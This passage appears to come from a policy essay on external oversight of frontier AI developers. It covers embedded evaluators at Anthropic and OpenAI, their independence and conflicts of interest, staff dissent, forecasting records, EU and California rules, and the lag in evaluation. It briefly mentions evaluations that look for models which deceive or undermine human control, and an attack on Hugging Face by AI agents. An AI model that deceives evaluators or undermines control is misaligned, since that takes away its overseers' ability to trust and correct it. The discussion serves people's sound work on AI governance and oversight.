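| Assessor | Host | Work | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with broad access assess the company's risks | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
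| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for models that undermine human control, during training, testing and use by staff | Apollo can publish reports and explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Transluce shares its findings with OpenAI and the public |

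OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. He says it may meet the weaker promise OpenAI made in the White House accord.

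An agreed scope seriously limits the search for blind spots, because the company helps choose the questions and will naturally send assessors towards the dangers it already worries about. A team that had come to OpenAI in June to review its tests for deception might never have asked whether anyone was monitoring its cybersecurity tests. An evaluator free to look anywhere might have asked, though six people can't examine everything at a company of that size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its evaluation as essential. If Apollo uses that right fully, readers will at least know what it could not examine.

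Embedded evaluators also have little power. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges is right that METR has less power than bank examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss for finding a problem. But removing METR would embarrass Anthropic after it announced the arrangement so publicly, which gives METR some protection.

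### Do evaluators share the default future?

Evaluators and developers know each other well. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

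AI research has always been a small community, and former employees are good at judging models, as people in the industry point out. But their skill doesn't make them independent. Friendship might make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a company, and conflict-of-interest rules can reduce that problem. Those rules do little about a belief that evaluators and developers both hold, because neither side thinks of it as a conflict.

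The evidence is mixed on whether METR and Anthropic share a default future. In January 2025, 18 months before the break-in, METR argued that AI models can be dangerous before their public release, rejecting one of the frameworks' main assumptions. Its reviewers have also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in detail. However, safety frameworks were METR's idea, and Karnofsky has worked on them with both METR and Anthropic. Evaluators and developers are therefore likely to agree on which dangers matter most and on using thresholds to handle them. METR tends to reject an argument but accept its conclusion, which could be because the conclusions were right or because both organisations began with similarly low estimates of the risk.

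One remedy is to let more people see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in, doubts that evaluators can verify much yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls for investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much as they can. Scientists outside the industry could then bring a different perspective, and would have less to gain than employees from moving fast. They could also tell which evaluators are too friendly. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

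Another remedy is to choose evaluators from other fields. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has talked to Hugging Face, which has been the victim of an attack by AI agents. People from other fields notice different things. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore how much a model's responses vary. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, so the people most likely to assume a different default future will see less of the evidence.

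Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have good reason to look for faults, but they probably share the belief that nobody will slow down.

### Staff who disagree

Employees already have the access that outside evaluators have to negotiate for. At OpenAI, some had used it to warn executives about the poorly monitored tests, so the company's main problem seems to have been how its leaders responded to objections.

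People now disagree more openly about the larger plan. In September, Cotra wrote that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. Amodei is one of them. When a chief executive argues in public for a slower pace, employees can more easily say the same at work. But his company's business can still depend on developing AI quickly, as Polaroid's depended on selling film.

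California's Senate Bill 53 gives some dissenters a right to a reply. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and must send each person who reports a concern through it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. They must also pass the reports to their officers and directors, generally every quarter. The companies' safety frameworks are not known to contain anything this close to a duty to reply. But the law leaves out many engineers, and it lets a company answer that it investigated and decided to keep to its schedule.

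### Forecasts from outside

Outside forecasters can show that a company's expectation is unusual, but their record on AI gives little reason to defer to them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, to predict future developments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI models.

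These were only a few related questions, and events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the errors all went in the same direction. The outsiders also had a default future, in which AI improved more slowly, and a developer that had adopted it would have been less prepared.

Conditional forecasts may be more useful. In a 2025 study by the institute, the typical biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030, but a model had done it by the time the study came out. Although they were wrong about the date, they had identified a capability to watch for and estimated how much it would raise the risk. A developer could ask outsiders for more forecasts of this kind and commit to reviewing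 its plan if the condition is met.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closer than California's law to making developers state and test their assumptions. A company that signs its safety chapter has to do several relevant things:

- It must write risk scenarios for each serious danger it identifies.
- Its tests must include open-ended ones, in which testers explore a model for behaviour nobody expected.
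- It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.
- When it decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it must describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

To estimate timing, a company has to write down part of its default future. The duty to describe conditions is probably why OpenAI records them in its legal framework. The other two duties are narrower than they sound. A risk scenario in the code describes how a model could cause harm, whereas Shell's scenarios described different worlds in which to try out a plan. Open-ended testing may uncover a surprising ability in the model, but it doesn't test the company's expectations about rivals, governments and its own staff.

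The code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases, but it doesn't require anyone to challenge the plan itself. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries, so outsiders might never see the assumptions behind the plan. The code is voluntary, although a developer that doesn't sign it must show some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

California's law requires a large developer to review its published framework at least once a year and explain any significant change. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The law does not require the developer to state what future the framework assumes or to test that assumption. It also defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", so it relies on foresight, as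 the frameworks do. The law mainly helps by giving outsiders a document from which they can infer the assumptions.

Legal duties can also lead a company to write two sets of rules. Calvin complained that Anthropic had created a weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its main policy, and that this framework contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document, and the changes to the main policy, as necessary for flexibility. But if the stricter document is voluntary, an employee will have weaker grounds for challenging a decision.

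### Secrecy, cost and speed

Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it could help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially valuable. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for business, because a technique that speeds up one company's research would probably speed up its rivals'. But outsiders need evidence about how fast AI is improving AI to judge whether a threshold has been crossed, and that evidence will often reveal how to make AI improve faster. A government agency could inspect it without publishing it, but the agency would need enough expertise.

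Publishing too little also harms safety. Cotra notes that competitors face social and legal barriers to sharing detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety work mostly from public documents. Those documents rarely contain enough detail to copy a method.

A fair objection to testing every assumption is that it takes too much time. A long risk report occupies people who could be improving safeguards, and someone can always think of another way for an argument to fail. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be real, how much they would damage the argument, and how much work they would take to resolve. A company could then focus on the defeaters that matter most, provided the people ranking them don't dismiss a danger because it is unfamiliar.

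Speed is the hardest problem. METR's review of automated research covered models dated 15 July, but METR published it 113 days later. At the rate METR measured for software tasks, AI's abilities double in about 110 days. Anthropic could therefore have had models twice as capable by the time the public learned that the earlier ones might have crossed an early-warning threshold. In August, its staff were already making heavy use of the stronger of two unreleased models. Embedded evaluators can raise a concern with the company long before they publish, but someone there still has to be willing to delay a training run while the concern is investigated.
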